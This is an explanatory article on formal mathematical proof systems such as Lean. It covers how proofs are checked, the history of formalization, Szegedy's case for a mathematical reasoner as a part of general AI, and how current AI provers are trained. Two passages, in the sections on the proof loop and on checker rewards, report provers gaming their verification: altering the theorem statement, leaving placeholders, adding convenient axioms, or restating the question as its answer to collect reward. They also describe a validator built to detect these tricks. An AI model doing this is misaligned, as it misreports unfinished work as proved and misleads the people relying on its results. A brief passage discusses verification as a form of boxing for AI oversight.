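# Formal mathematical reasoning systems: how close they are to human level and what they offer other AI systems

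## Formal proofs, proof checkers and the meaning of "human level"

A formal mathematical reasoning system is software that writes proofs in a precise computer language, so that a second, much smaller program can check every step. The idea of machine proof is about as old as artificial intelligence. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites a 1956 report by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. With few exceptions, people had to supply the proofs of research-level theorems themselves until 2026. In November of that year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the community rushed to check it.

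In 2019, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that formal mathematical reasoning systems could reach human level within a decade and then serve as a reasoning component for AI in general. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what a checked proof is and what "human level" means.

### From a journal proof to a formal one

A proof in a journal is an argument written by one specialist for others. It leaves out steps the reader can fill in and cites results the author trusts. Referees read it and decide whether they believe it. This mostly works, but less well when a proof is very long or relies on computation. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson ran into this problem in 1998, when they announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid. Twelve referees worked on the proof for years until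 they "became exhausted and quit" (Hales, 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). The full proof appeared in 2006, but *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) notes that the referees never completely certified it.

A formal proof leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Doing this by hand is possible only in theory, so mathematicians use proof assistants, which are programs that check definitions, statements and proofs written in them by a person or an AI system. Well-known proof assistants include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, but mathematicians now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013.

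### A small example: the sum of two even numbers

Here is a fact that nobody doubts: the sum of two even numbers is even. The textbook proof takes one line. If m = 2s and n = 2t, then m + n = 2(s + t). In Lean, a complete version looks like this, adapted from a tutorial by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
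  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  omega
```

Everything from `theorem` up to `:= by` is the statement. It introduces two integers m and n, assumes that each is even (the assumptions are named `hm` and `hn`), and asserts that m + n is even. The four lines below it are the proof.

While someone is writing the proof, Lean displays the proof state, which is the list of goals still to be proved together with the assumptions available for each. At the start there is one goal, after the ⊢ sign:

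```
m n : ℤ
hm : Even m
hn : Even n
⊢ Even (m + n)
```

Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that changes this state. The library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r, so the assumption `hm` contains a number whose double is m. The tactic `obtain` takes that number out, names it s, and records the equation m = s + s under the name `hs`. The second line does the same for n. To show that m + n is even, one now has to produce a number whose double is m + n, and `use s + t` puts one forward. The goal changes accordingly:

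```
m n s : ℤ
hs : m = s + s
t : ℤ
ht : n = t + t
⊢ m + n = s + t + (s + t)
```

The remaining goal is arithmetic. The tactic `omega`, which settles linear arithmetic over the integers, closes it and leaves no goals. If the writer had proposed s instead of s + t, the goal would have become m + n = s + s, which is false whenever t is not zero, and `omega` would have returned an error.

Once no goals remain, Lean still has to check the proof, because tactics are programs, some of them complicated, and can have bugs. As they run, tactics assemble a proof term, a single formal object that contains the whole argument. In this case the term is roughly a pair, consisting of the number s + t and a derivation of the equation that this number has to satisfy. Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small trusted part of the system, which checks that the term proves the statement. If it does, two blue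 check marks appear beside the theorem in the editor. The worst a buggy tactic can do, according to Lean's reference manual, is therefore to produce a confusing error message.

This design makes formal proof attractive for AI. The kernel would check those four lines in the same way whether they came from a careful mathematician, a language model or a program that tries tactics at random. Only the kernel has to be trusted, and it can be small. The kernel of HOL Light, which Hales's team used for the Kepler conjecture, is a few hundred lines of code. Kernels do occasionally have bugs, so Lean now comes with four additional ones (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), one of which rechecks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

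### The statement and its proof

In ordinary speech, "theorem" can mean a claim or a claim with its proof, but Lean separates the statement from the proof. If the four lines of the proof above are replaced with the placeholder `sorry`, Lean will still process the statement and warn that the proof is missing. Even a false statement can compile this way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false because Lean counts zero as a natural number.

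The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to read the definitions to find out whether that statement means what the English sentence means. This takes a few seconds for even numbers. Mathlib, the library in the first line of the example, defines "even" using r + r, while the official Lean textbook defines its own version using 2 × b, and a reader can see at once that these agree. It is a much bigger job for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Xena reports that one recent formal statement of it depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have.

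Mathlib began in 2017 and now contains, by Hales's count, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions is short, and fairly safe to take at face value because those definitions have passed human review. New proofs can also cite its theorems instead of starting from the axioms, which saves work. The ZIB tutorial runs a search command called `exact?` on the goal from the example above and finds a one-line proof that uses a library theorem about sums of integers.

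### Older kinds of automation

Computers could prove some things unaided long before language models. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment makes it true. First-order provers such as E and Vampire work in a richer logic, deriving consequences from axioms and the negation of the goal until they reach a contradiction. A fair search will eventually find a proof if the goal follows from the axioms, but may never end if it doesn't. "Hammers" connect such tools to proof assistants. Isabelle's Sledgehammer picks out library facts that look relevant, sends them to outside provers and tries to rebuild the result inside Isabelle. Jiang and colleagues stress that this automation is powerful within restricted languages but does not extend to mathematics at large. Proof assistants, by contrast, can express nearly anything a mathematician might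 want to say, but for a long time a human had to supply the ideas while automation filled the small gaps (as `omega` does above). De Moura's stated goal for Lean was to combine a small trusted kernel with solver-style convenience.

### What formalization cost before AI

Formalizing proofs took people a lot of work, and the Kepler conjecture is the standard example. Hales, frustrated with the referees, announced a project in 2003 to formalize his proof, and a large international team finished it in 2014. He estimates that it took 20 work-years and about half a million lines of proof scripts, or roughly 100 lines per person per day at 250 working days a year.

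Smaller projects were slow too. Jeremy Avigad and three colleagues needed about a year, much of it part-time, to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among larger numbers. *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* reports that Avigad, once practised, could formalize about a page of the textbook in an eight-hour day. Three and a half pages on one error estimate became 37 pages of script. A decade later one person formalized the theorem in a different system in about seven work weeks, according to *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016). Formalizers use the "de Bruijn factor", the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the original, to measure how much a proof grows. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as a typical value and describes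 10 as not unusual.

Those 20 work-years went partly into improving the proof itself. For most of the project, Hales asked himself each week whether it would help more to formalize the existing proof or to improve the mathematics, and until shortly before the end he chose the latter. The team replaced the original way of cutting up space with a better one, introduced new concepts and corrected hundreds of small errors. Hales and colleagues note that they verified the redesigned proof, so nobody can say that the original was free of error.

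In autoformalization, an AI model does this work by reading a paper and writing the formal version. The term covers statements as well as proofs, and a translated statement has to mean the same as the original. Taylor distinguishes it from "semi-autoformalization", in which a human guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. Formalization now takes much less time. Early in 2026, Taylor and a collaborator had two of their papers formalized in Lean within a month. In August, Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, producing 13 million lines.

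Lines of code are a poor unit for comparing the two eras, though, because AI-written code can be very wordy. Hales notes that after the company Math Inc. autoformalized a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The Kepler team was also producing new mathematics as it went, while the Fermat run worked from a theorem with a proof that experts had accepted for decades.

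### Which humans?

In 2021, the number theorist Michael Harris took up Szegedy's forecast in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an entry in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He asks which humans "human level" refers to. If the standard is the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, then nearly all mathematicians fall short of it. Others have set the standard that high. IBM chose to beat the world champion in chess, and a prize for computer proofs that Edward Fredkin's foundation set up in 1983 required a result that might compete for a Fields Medal. Harris suspects that Szegedy had a similar standard in mind, since it is hard to see what else he could mean. Systems might reach a lower standard much sooner, but doing so might mean much less.

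Harris then raises a second difficulty, which seems more serious. His colleague Jean-Michel Kantor asks whether a computer could come up with the Poincaré conjecture itself, the question that Henri Poincaré reached while trying to understand three-dimensional spaces and that Grigori Perelman answered about a century later. Coming up with such a question is a different activity from proving a theorem, and a machine could improve at proof indefinitely without getting any better at posing questions.

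A usable yardstick has to deal with both difficulties. For the first, the sensible reference group is professional mathematicians working in the relevant area, neither the general public nor only the medallists. For the second, one has to judge the parts of the work separately. Five abilities cover most of what mathematicians do, and the even-number example has room for all of them:

- Proving given statements. The system receives the Lean statement up to `:= by` and has to supply the rest.
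- Formalizing. It receives the English sentence, or a whole paper, and has to write both the statement and the proof in Lean without changing the meaning.
- Conjecturing. Nobody supplies a sentence. Someone has to notice that sums of even numbers keep coming out even, wonder whether multiples of three behave the same way, and judge which guesses deserve the effort of a proof.
- Building definitions and theories. Someone has to invent "even" in the first place, and later see that even numbers and multiples of three are cases of one idea, divisibility, which makes many other proofs shorter.
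- Explaining. A reader should come away knowing why the fact is true: if two piles of stones each split into pairs with nothing left over, so does the combined pile.

### Why the abilities come apart

Human mathematicians are uneven as well. Poincaré's papers on topology founded a field, but they contain "numerous errors, both large and small", according to their translator John Stillwell, quoted in Silicon Reckoner. Stillwell left the serious errors in place because they drove Poincaré's thinking forward. A proof checker would have rejected much of this work, which was some of the most fertile mathematics of its time. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a conversation with the research group Epoch AI, made the related point that some mathematicians think in shapes and others in words.

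A more specific reason to expect gaps in AI systems is that only some mathematical work can be checked automatically. A system trying to prove a given statement can make ten thousand attempts and keep one that the kernel accepts, and nobody has to read the failures. Formalization can be checked only in part, since Lean can reject a broken proof but can't detect a statement that looks faithful but means the wrong thing. No comparable program exists for conjectures, definitions and explanations, so an expert would have to read ten thousand mediocre conjectures to evaluate them. The kernel also checks only validity, so an ugly proof passes as easily as an elegant one.

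The results of 2026 fit this picture. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems". They also discuss OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came with a Lean proof. They have little doubt that the solution is correct but find the accompanying prose mostly incomprehensible. Judged by that result alone, a system would rank above nearly every mathematician at proving and below an average one at explaining. An example involving reusable theory comes from a team formalizing sphere packing in eight dimensions. The team tried to clean up AI-generated code for the theorem but found it easier to discard the code and redo the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

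There is no agreed way to weight five such verdicts and combine them into one. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and by that standard machine proof is close to what matters most in the subject. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its real product. Hales and Collas could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about how close it is to human level.

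## The argument that a mathematical reasoner would serve AI in general

Christian Szegedy (2019) predicted in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that machines would overtake people in general reasoning within a decade. He thought the best way to get there was to first build a superhuman mathematical reasoner that learns through autoformalization.

Szegedy became more cautious in print. In the draft, autoformalization "enables" a human-level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade. In the version he published a year later (Szegedy, 2020), it "could enable" one, as Silicon Reckoner quotes it, and the abstract no longer mentions a reasoning component for other AI systems. He became less cautious again in 2024, when he moved his target from 2029 to 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026).

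### Anything stated precisely

The argument starts from a broad view of mathematics. Szegedy treats reasoning about anything precise as mathematical reasoning, and he counts a description as precise if someone could write it as a computer program. His example is the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. A few lines of code can test any one starting number, but only a proof covers them all. A proof is also needed to show that a program never crashes, that a chip multiplies correctly or that a physical model has a certain consequence.

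He also writes that essentially every mathematical statement amounts to asking whether some program ever stops, which is too strong. Whether a statement has a proof from given axioms does reduce to such a question, since a program can list all possible proofs and stop if it finds a proof of the statement. The correction does not undermine the argument, which only needs precise questions to have answers that one can try to prove.

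The next premise is that a system able to learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics would have broad uses. Szegedy expects that it could probably learn any science too, once someone had formalized the science precisely, and the argument depends heavily on that condition. He would call a SAT solver, by contrast, a specialist. One such solver produced a 200-terabyte proof of a famous conjecture, yet a SAT solver can't show that a + b = b + a for all integers, because that covers infinitely many cases.

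### Why the prover has to read

Szegedy gives three reasons why a prover that handles only formal statements and never sees English would make little progress, though it would be simpler to build. It would lack statements to practise on, because people had formalized only a tiny share of mathematics. If it invented its own definitions, it would produce what he calls "alien mathematics", which nobody could read or evaluate. And people would have to formalize each new field by hand before the prover could be useful there.

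A program could in principle set its own exercises if somebody could define which theorems are interesting. Nobody knows how to do this, and tastes change, so a topic that mattered a century ago may look trivial now. Szegedy therefore relies on the human literature, which reflects centuries of judgement about what is worth proving.

He then argues that reading and proving are easier to learn together than separately. Papers skip steps, and a better prover can fill in larger gaps. A better translator gives the prover more statements to practise on.

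Mathematics is also a better place to start than programming because translation errors are easier to detect. If a model turns an English request into a program, running the program doesn't reveal whether it does what the person meant. But most published theorems are true, so if the prover refutes a model's translation of one, the translation is probably wrong.

### The loop, step by step

In the simplest design, a translator proposes several formal versions of a sentence, a prover tries to prove or refute each one, and the versions that turn out to be true and nontrivial become training examples. Szegedy thought this would be too brittle because papers use notation loosely and state assumptions in distant paragraphs or in other books.

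His alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to statements so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. The translator then only has to predict an embedding close to that of the right formal statement.

1. One network, e, assigns an embedding e(s) to every formal statement s that the system has already proved.
2. A second network, a, looks at an image p of a page and predicts the embedding of its correct formal version, so that a(p) ≈ e(s). These predictions are the targets.
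3. A third network starts from proved theorems and chooses inference steps that should lead towards the targets. Each step follows a valid rule, so everything it reaches is true.
4. When a new theorem lands close to a target, the system checks that it isn't trivial and pairs it with the page.
5. The new pairs retrain the translator, the search records retrain the other two networks, and the next round begins.

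For example, a textbook sentence about the sum of two even numbers gives the system a target. The system searches forward from the definition of "even" until it derives a formal theorem whose embedding is close enough to the target to count as a match. If the search misses, the system can still learn from it as a success by treating the result it reached as the goal.

Szegedy suggested a hand-made dictionary covering fewer than a thousand formal definitions as a starting point for the translator. He also pointed to the book on the Kepler proof, which labels a few hundred statements to match their formal versions.

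Szegedy expected the system to check papers first and to solve problems at or above human level soon after, leaving mathematicians to pose questions and set directions. After further training on a programming language, it could take a request in English and return a formal specification, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. He thought its most important use would be as a reasoning engine inside systems that also perceive the world. He says much less about how it would connect to those systems than about the loop.

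### What AlphaZero did and did not show

Szegedy's main reason for optimism was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a tree search looked ahead, and the results of the games trained the network. The network had fewer than 50 million parameters but held more go knowledge than generations of players had collected. Proof search also involves choosing good moves in an enormous tree, so the same method might work there.

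Szegedy acknowledged that theorem proving differs from go in several ways. A go program always has an opponent of its own strength, which gives it problems of about the right difficulty, while someone has to find problems for a prover. A go program has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, but a prover can cite any theorem in a growing library. Nearly every game of go has a winner to learn from, whereas a prover learns very little from a failed proof attempt. Go skill also stays concentrated because a player must be able to answer any other player, while mathematics spreads over loosely connected fields with their own styles of argument. Szegedy conceded that it might be impossible to compress all of those styles into one system.

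His group did have evidence that the proving half could work. In *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, a set of conference slides, Szegedy (2020) reported that a prover that had learned from human proofs proved 50% of a library of theorems for HOL Light. One that learned without human proofs proved 56%, and a combination of the two proved 60%. Most proofs found this way were short, though, and the case for the translating half rested largely on analogies with machine translation and image generation.

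One skeptic, mechvel (2020), replied in *Agda and machine learning*, on a mailing list for the proof assistant Agda, that no mathematician would currently ask a program how to prove a theorem, and expected powerful provers for algebra in 20 to 40 years.

### Language models took the direct route

Much of the 2019 design turned out to be unnecessary.

| | Szegedy's plan in 2019 | What came |
|---|---|---|
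| Input | Images of pages | Text |
| Translation | Into an embedding | Straight into formal code |
| Networks | Graph networks that read formulas as trees | Large language models |
| Starting knowledge | A small dictionary and a few matched statements | General training on text and code |
| Proof assistant | HOL Light or a close relative | Mostly Lean, which then lacked a large library |

By July 2020 he was already changing his approach. His slides from that month discuss GPT-3, then a new language model, and propose training large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal. The systems eventually built can be very simple. *Who verifies the verifier?*, a commentary on a Google DeepMind paper from May 2026, describes an agent in which a language model writes a proof in Lean, the compiler checks it, and the model uses any error messages in its next attempt.

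The first sign that direct translation could work came in 2022, when Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, published *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They showed a few worked examples to Codex, a language model for code, and had it translate 150 school competition problems into Isabelle. They checked the results by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect. This surprised them, because Isabelle's largest proof archive could have made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and almost no text paired English with Isabelle. The most common fault was a mismatch between informal and formal concepts. For example, Codex made up a formal name for "linear function", but got the problem right after it had seen an example involving the equation of a line.

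The one-in-four figure is out of date now that Claude has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, but the second half of the experiment still matters for the argument. The team gave the translated statements to a separate prover, kept the proofs that Isabelle accepted, retrained the prover on them and repeated the process. The prover's success rate on a standard set of competition problems rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. The translator did not learn from the process, so the experiment tested only whether translation helps proving, which is one direction of Szegedy's loop.

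### Four ways to fail, in hindsight

Szegedy named four ways the loop could break down. One was that the translator might start out too poor to produce the examples it needs to improve. General training on text and code has largely removed this worry, since Codex could translate a quarter of the problems before any loop existed.

Another risk was that mistranslations would reinforce themselves. If a statement is true but means something different from the original, a weak filter lets it through, the translator trains on it, and the next batch is worse. As rules of thumb, Szegedy proposed discarding statements that the prover can settle without the theorems the paper relies on, discarding very long ones, and translating statements back into English to compare them with the originals. He called this filtering one of the weakest points of his plan, and it is still hard. Wu and colleagues avoided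 the problem by training only the prover, which can learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement. Slides on large-scale autoformalization from the Topos Institute (2026) still list "Is the formalization the same?" as the first challenge.

The loop could also get stuck if the translator produces mostly false statements, because the prover would then have little it can prove and neither would improve. Szegedy hoped that forward exploration would help, because it produces true statements even when some translations fail. If that was not enough, the system could accept looser matches, at the risk of letting in more mistranslations.

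Finally, the system might master one field and never be able to start on the next. Something milder has happened with Math, Inc.'s system Gauss. It needed only the paper to formalize the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof, but Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas, so Gauss could not formalize proofs there. People and models can write the missing definitions, so this limit looks temporary.

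### From a component that reasons to a layer that checks

By September 2025 Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph Labs, and his argument had changed somewhat. In 2019 the mathematical system was supposed to reason for other systems, but now much of its value lay in checking their reasoning. The show notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) contrast the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to errors and subversion, with formal reasoning that is provably correct. They present checked reasoning as a path to both safer and stronger AI, because it supplies reliable training data for models that could surpass human scientists in specialized domains. *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, a later interview, describes the goal as a machine-checkable layer underneath all reasoning.

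Morph called the safety half of the argument "trustless alignment". The company argued that if anyone can check an AI system's outputs, safety no longer depends on trusting how the system was trained. The newsletter *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) quotes this and objects that it describes boxing, which means policing the boundary between an AI system and the world, rather than alignment, which would make that policing unnecessary. It expresses uncertainty about how much the distinction matters. The distinction matters at least for effects the specification leaves out, because a proof that code meets its specification guarantees nothing about them.

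Math, Inc., where Szegedy now works, partly recognizes this. Its statement *A new dawn* promises solutions that are both verified against a formal specification and validated against the informal constraints of the task. A kernel can do the verification, but the statement doesn't explain what would do the validation.

### Uncertain premises

Most practical reasoning doesn't start from axioms. Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, describes the traditional contrast between deduction, which gives certainty, and science, which reasons from data to general laws that later evidence can overturn. Doctors and engineers mostly reason from data, which even a perfect prover cannot supply.

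The usual reply is that uncertainty has its own mathematics. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, calls probability theory "surprisingly accommodating" and sees no reason in principle to exempt even love from formalization. The reply is right as far as it goes, but a small calculation shows its limit. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. If 1% of patients have the disease, the chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

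0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If 10% of patients have it, the answer is about 67%. A kernel would accept both derivations, but which one applies to a given patient depends on the actual rate, which someone has to measure. Formal reasoning still helps by requiring the assumptions to be stated and ruling out mistakes between them and the conclusion, but it can't show that the assumptions are true.

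### Knowing what to ask

A harder problem, I would say for Szegedy's argument in particular, is that making a question precise is often most of the work.

Avigad imagines a mayor who asks a chatbot to design a bridge. Engineers can check the load calculations, but the council also has to decide whether the bridge should favour lorries or cyclists and whose neighbourhood gets the traffic. Avigad writes that "we often don't know what we want," and finding out takes deliberation.

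Miranda replies that the division of labour is still a good one. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement but a very long proof, and checking the translation of a statement takes far less work than checking its proof. People may still have to decide what to ask. The division works best when the statement is short and its definitions are familiar, but no library like Mathlib defines the terms in the council's wishes.

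Szegedy's own remark about programming adds to the difficulty. His loop can learn to translate theorems because a false translation tends to fail in the prover. A wish for a bridge is neither true nor false, so a prover has nothing to refute, and skill at formalizing textbooks may not carry over to formalizing wishes. Avigad is more hopeful about the same example. In his view, mathematics helps people work out what they want by showing what each option would cost and what would probably follow from it. A formal reasoner could help the council this way without a complete specification of a good bridge.

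### A separate component, or a skill?

General models may also learn to reason mathematically themselves, leaving no separate reasoner to add to them. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the Fields medallist Paul Cohen, who said he could never analyse proofs as a "game" played with symbols on paper, and points to neural networks that were already succeeding at hard mathematical tasks without built-in symbolic machinery. Avigad considers a more radical possibility, in which neural networks draw conclusions directly from data and people stop using mathematical models to make decisions.

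The objection has mostly proved right on the narrower point. The language model in the DeepMind agent does the reasoning itself, and the separate part, Lean, only checks it. But a checker is useful even if the model has absorbed every mathematical skill, because users then don't have to trust the model. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, makes this case for formal systems, arguing that they make it possible to train and evaluate models whose reasoning a program can rigorously verify. Avigad answers the radical version of the objection by saying that people want reasons as well as answers, from an AI system as much as from a doctor or a contractor. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that companies are interested in mathematics because they see combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to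 general intelligence.

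## How current systems find formal proofs

Nearly all current provers work by guessing, checking the guess, and guessing again if it fails. The simplest example is the agent at the end of the last section, in which a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it. Most of the research aims to improve the guesses and make more use of the failed ones.

### One pass through the loop

For the even-number theorem, the prover receives the statement up to `:= by`. A step-by-step prover reads the proof state and proposes a single tactic, such as `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm`. Lean runs it and returns either a new proof state or an error. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as a tree search, which succeeds once some path reaches a state with no goals left. A whole-proof prover instead writes all four lines at once, and Lean checks the file.

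When a file fails, the checker returns error messages, like the one `use s` would have caused in the even-number proof, and these often show what went wrong. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in rejected proofs into seven groups. Some proofs left goals open, some cited theorems that don't exist, and some mixed up integers and natural numbers. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system whose repair prompt contains the surrounding Lean code, the statement, the failed proof and the errors. When two proofs both fail, the system asks a model which is the better starting point.

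A prover can also pass Lean's check without proving the theorem, for example by changing the statement, leaving a `sorry` in place or adding a convenient axiom. *h1*, a study from Meta (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate validator that compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects it if it uses such a trick.

### Why a thousand tries can be enough

Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

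1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for 5,000. A model with this success rate is therefore a strong prover, as long as something can identify a correct attempt.

The kernel can pick out the one correct proof among 1,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would pass about ten of them along with the correct one, so a proof it accepted would be correct only about one time in eleven. More attempts would not improve these odds, because the number of wrong proofs accepted would grow in proportion to the number of correct ones.

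Real provers do much worse than the formula suggests. In *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 128 separate proofs for each of 30 olympiad-style problems, and 4.6% of the attempts succeeded. If every problem had that success rate, 128 attempts would solve nearly all of them, but Gemini solved only six. All the successes came from those six problems, where about 23% of attempts worked.

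All the attempts come from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. If the earlier attempts missed a necessary trick, the thousandth will probably miss it too, and each failure is further evidence that q is very small for this problem. Progress on such problems requires changing the model, the plan or the size of the goal between attempts.

### Training on accepted proofs

One way to raise q is to train the model on its own successes, which researchers call expert iteration. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, did this with a small OpenAI language model:

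1. Train the model on human proofs from Mathlib, so that it can suggest a tactic for a given proof state.
2. Let it search for proofs of many formal statements. Nobody has to supply the proofs.
3. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts and split them into single steps.
4. Train the original model again on the human steps plus all the steps collected so far, and return to step 2.

The model also learned to estimate how long the rest of a proof would be, and these estimates determined where the search looked first. Goals that the search had visited but never proved served as negative examples.

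Eight rounds of expert iteration on about 25,000 Mathlib statements raised the success rate on unseen Mathlib statements from 56.3% to 62.6%, with one attempt per statement. Expert iteration also did far better than the same search without retraining, after the team adjusted for the computing power that retraining uses. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the field between methods given equal computing power.

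A Go program learns by playing a well-matched opponent, but a prover has none. Polu and colleagues found that a set of statements of sufficiently varied difficulty can take the opponent's place, because the model learns enough from proving the easier ones to prove some of the harder ones.

Later work added informal reasoning. In *Lean-STaR* (2024), a model trained only on tactics solved 43.0% of a standard set of competition problems, and one that also wrote out informal reasoning before each step solved 45.4%. The same paper warns that Lean's speed could become a bottleneck, and by 2026 it had for at least one team. Leang and colleagues built a training set of roughly 800,000 Lean-checked examples, then added variants without checking each one because checking had become too slow. Of the 2,000 variants they sampled and checked, 87.8% passed.

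### Rewards from the checker

Expert iteration trains a model to imitate successful proofs and mostly ignores failed ones. Reinforcement learning can use both. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. Leang and colleagues therefore kept only problems on which between one and five of the eight attempts succeeded.

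The gains from this stage have been fairly small where researchers have separated them out. *MathAdv* (2026) tested successive versions of one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on the same problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1.25% |
| After training on proofs | 9.06% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 11.25% |
| With tree search added | 16.56% |

The model learned mostly from training on proofs. Tree search added more than reinforcement learning, but it uses more computing power on every problem. Leang and colleagues also saw only modest gains from reinforcement learning, and think their earlier training on checked proofs had left little room for improvement. The gains may also be small because a single yes-or-no verdict gives little information about a long proof. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that gets more information from each attempt by having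 Lean mark which tactics were valid and where the first failure occurred.

Models also learn to exploit the reward. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for all real x with x² = 4 and leaves the answer blank. The prover can fill in "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this, and a model rewarded for acceptance will learn to do it again. The paper's system may propose new answers only if they are whole numbers or finite decimals, so it can't restate the question.

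### AlphaProof's guided search

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, adapts the go program AlphaZero to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its full design. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the proof state as input and outputs a list of promising tactics (the policy) and an estimate of how many steps remain (the value). Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

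The search repeatedly walks down the tree of proof states. At each state it picks the tactic a with the highest score, which is, leaving out one scaling factor,

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is higher when the proof looks closer to completion after tactic a. P(a) is the probability the policy assigns to a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a at this state, N is the total number of tries across all tactics at this state, and c sets how much the search explores.

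Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a state 16 times. It has tried tactic A 15 times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, and tactic B once, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2. A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65, and B scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.8. The search tries B next, although A has the higher Q and P, because it has tried B only once.

AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, so it samples a handful from the policy and samples more at states it keeps returning to. Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof searches each one separately and favours the one that looks hardest, since proving the others is useless if that one fails. *NanoProof* (2026) notes that a line of open provers searches the combined state instead. This can require far more computation. If two goals each have 100 possible continuations, searching them separately means examining 200 continuations,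 while searching the combined state means examining 10,000 combinations.

A version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Many were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. A scheduling program prioritised problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave more computing power to those AlphaProof had failed to solve. Only successful proofs and disproofs changed the network, so AlphaProof's reinforcement learning is closer to expert iteration than to GRPO.

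The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took about 100,000 more. The finished network solved roughly 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) using 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

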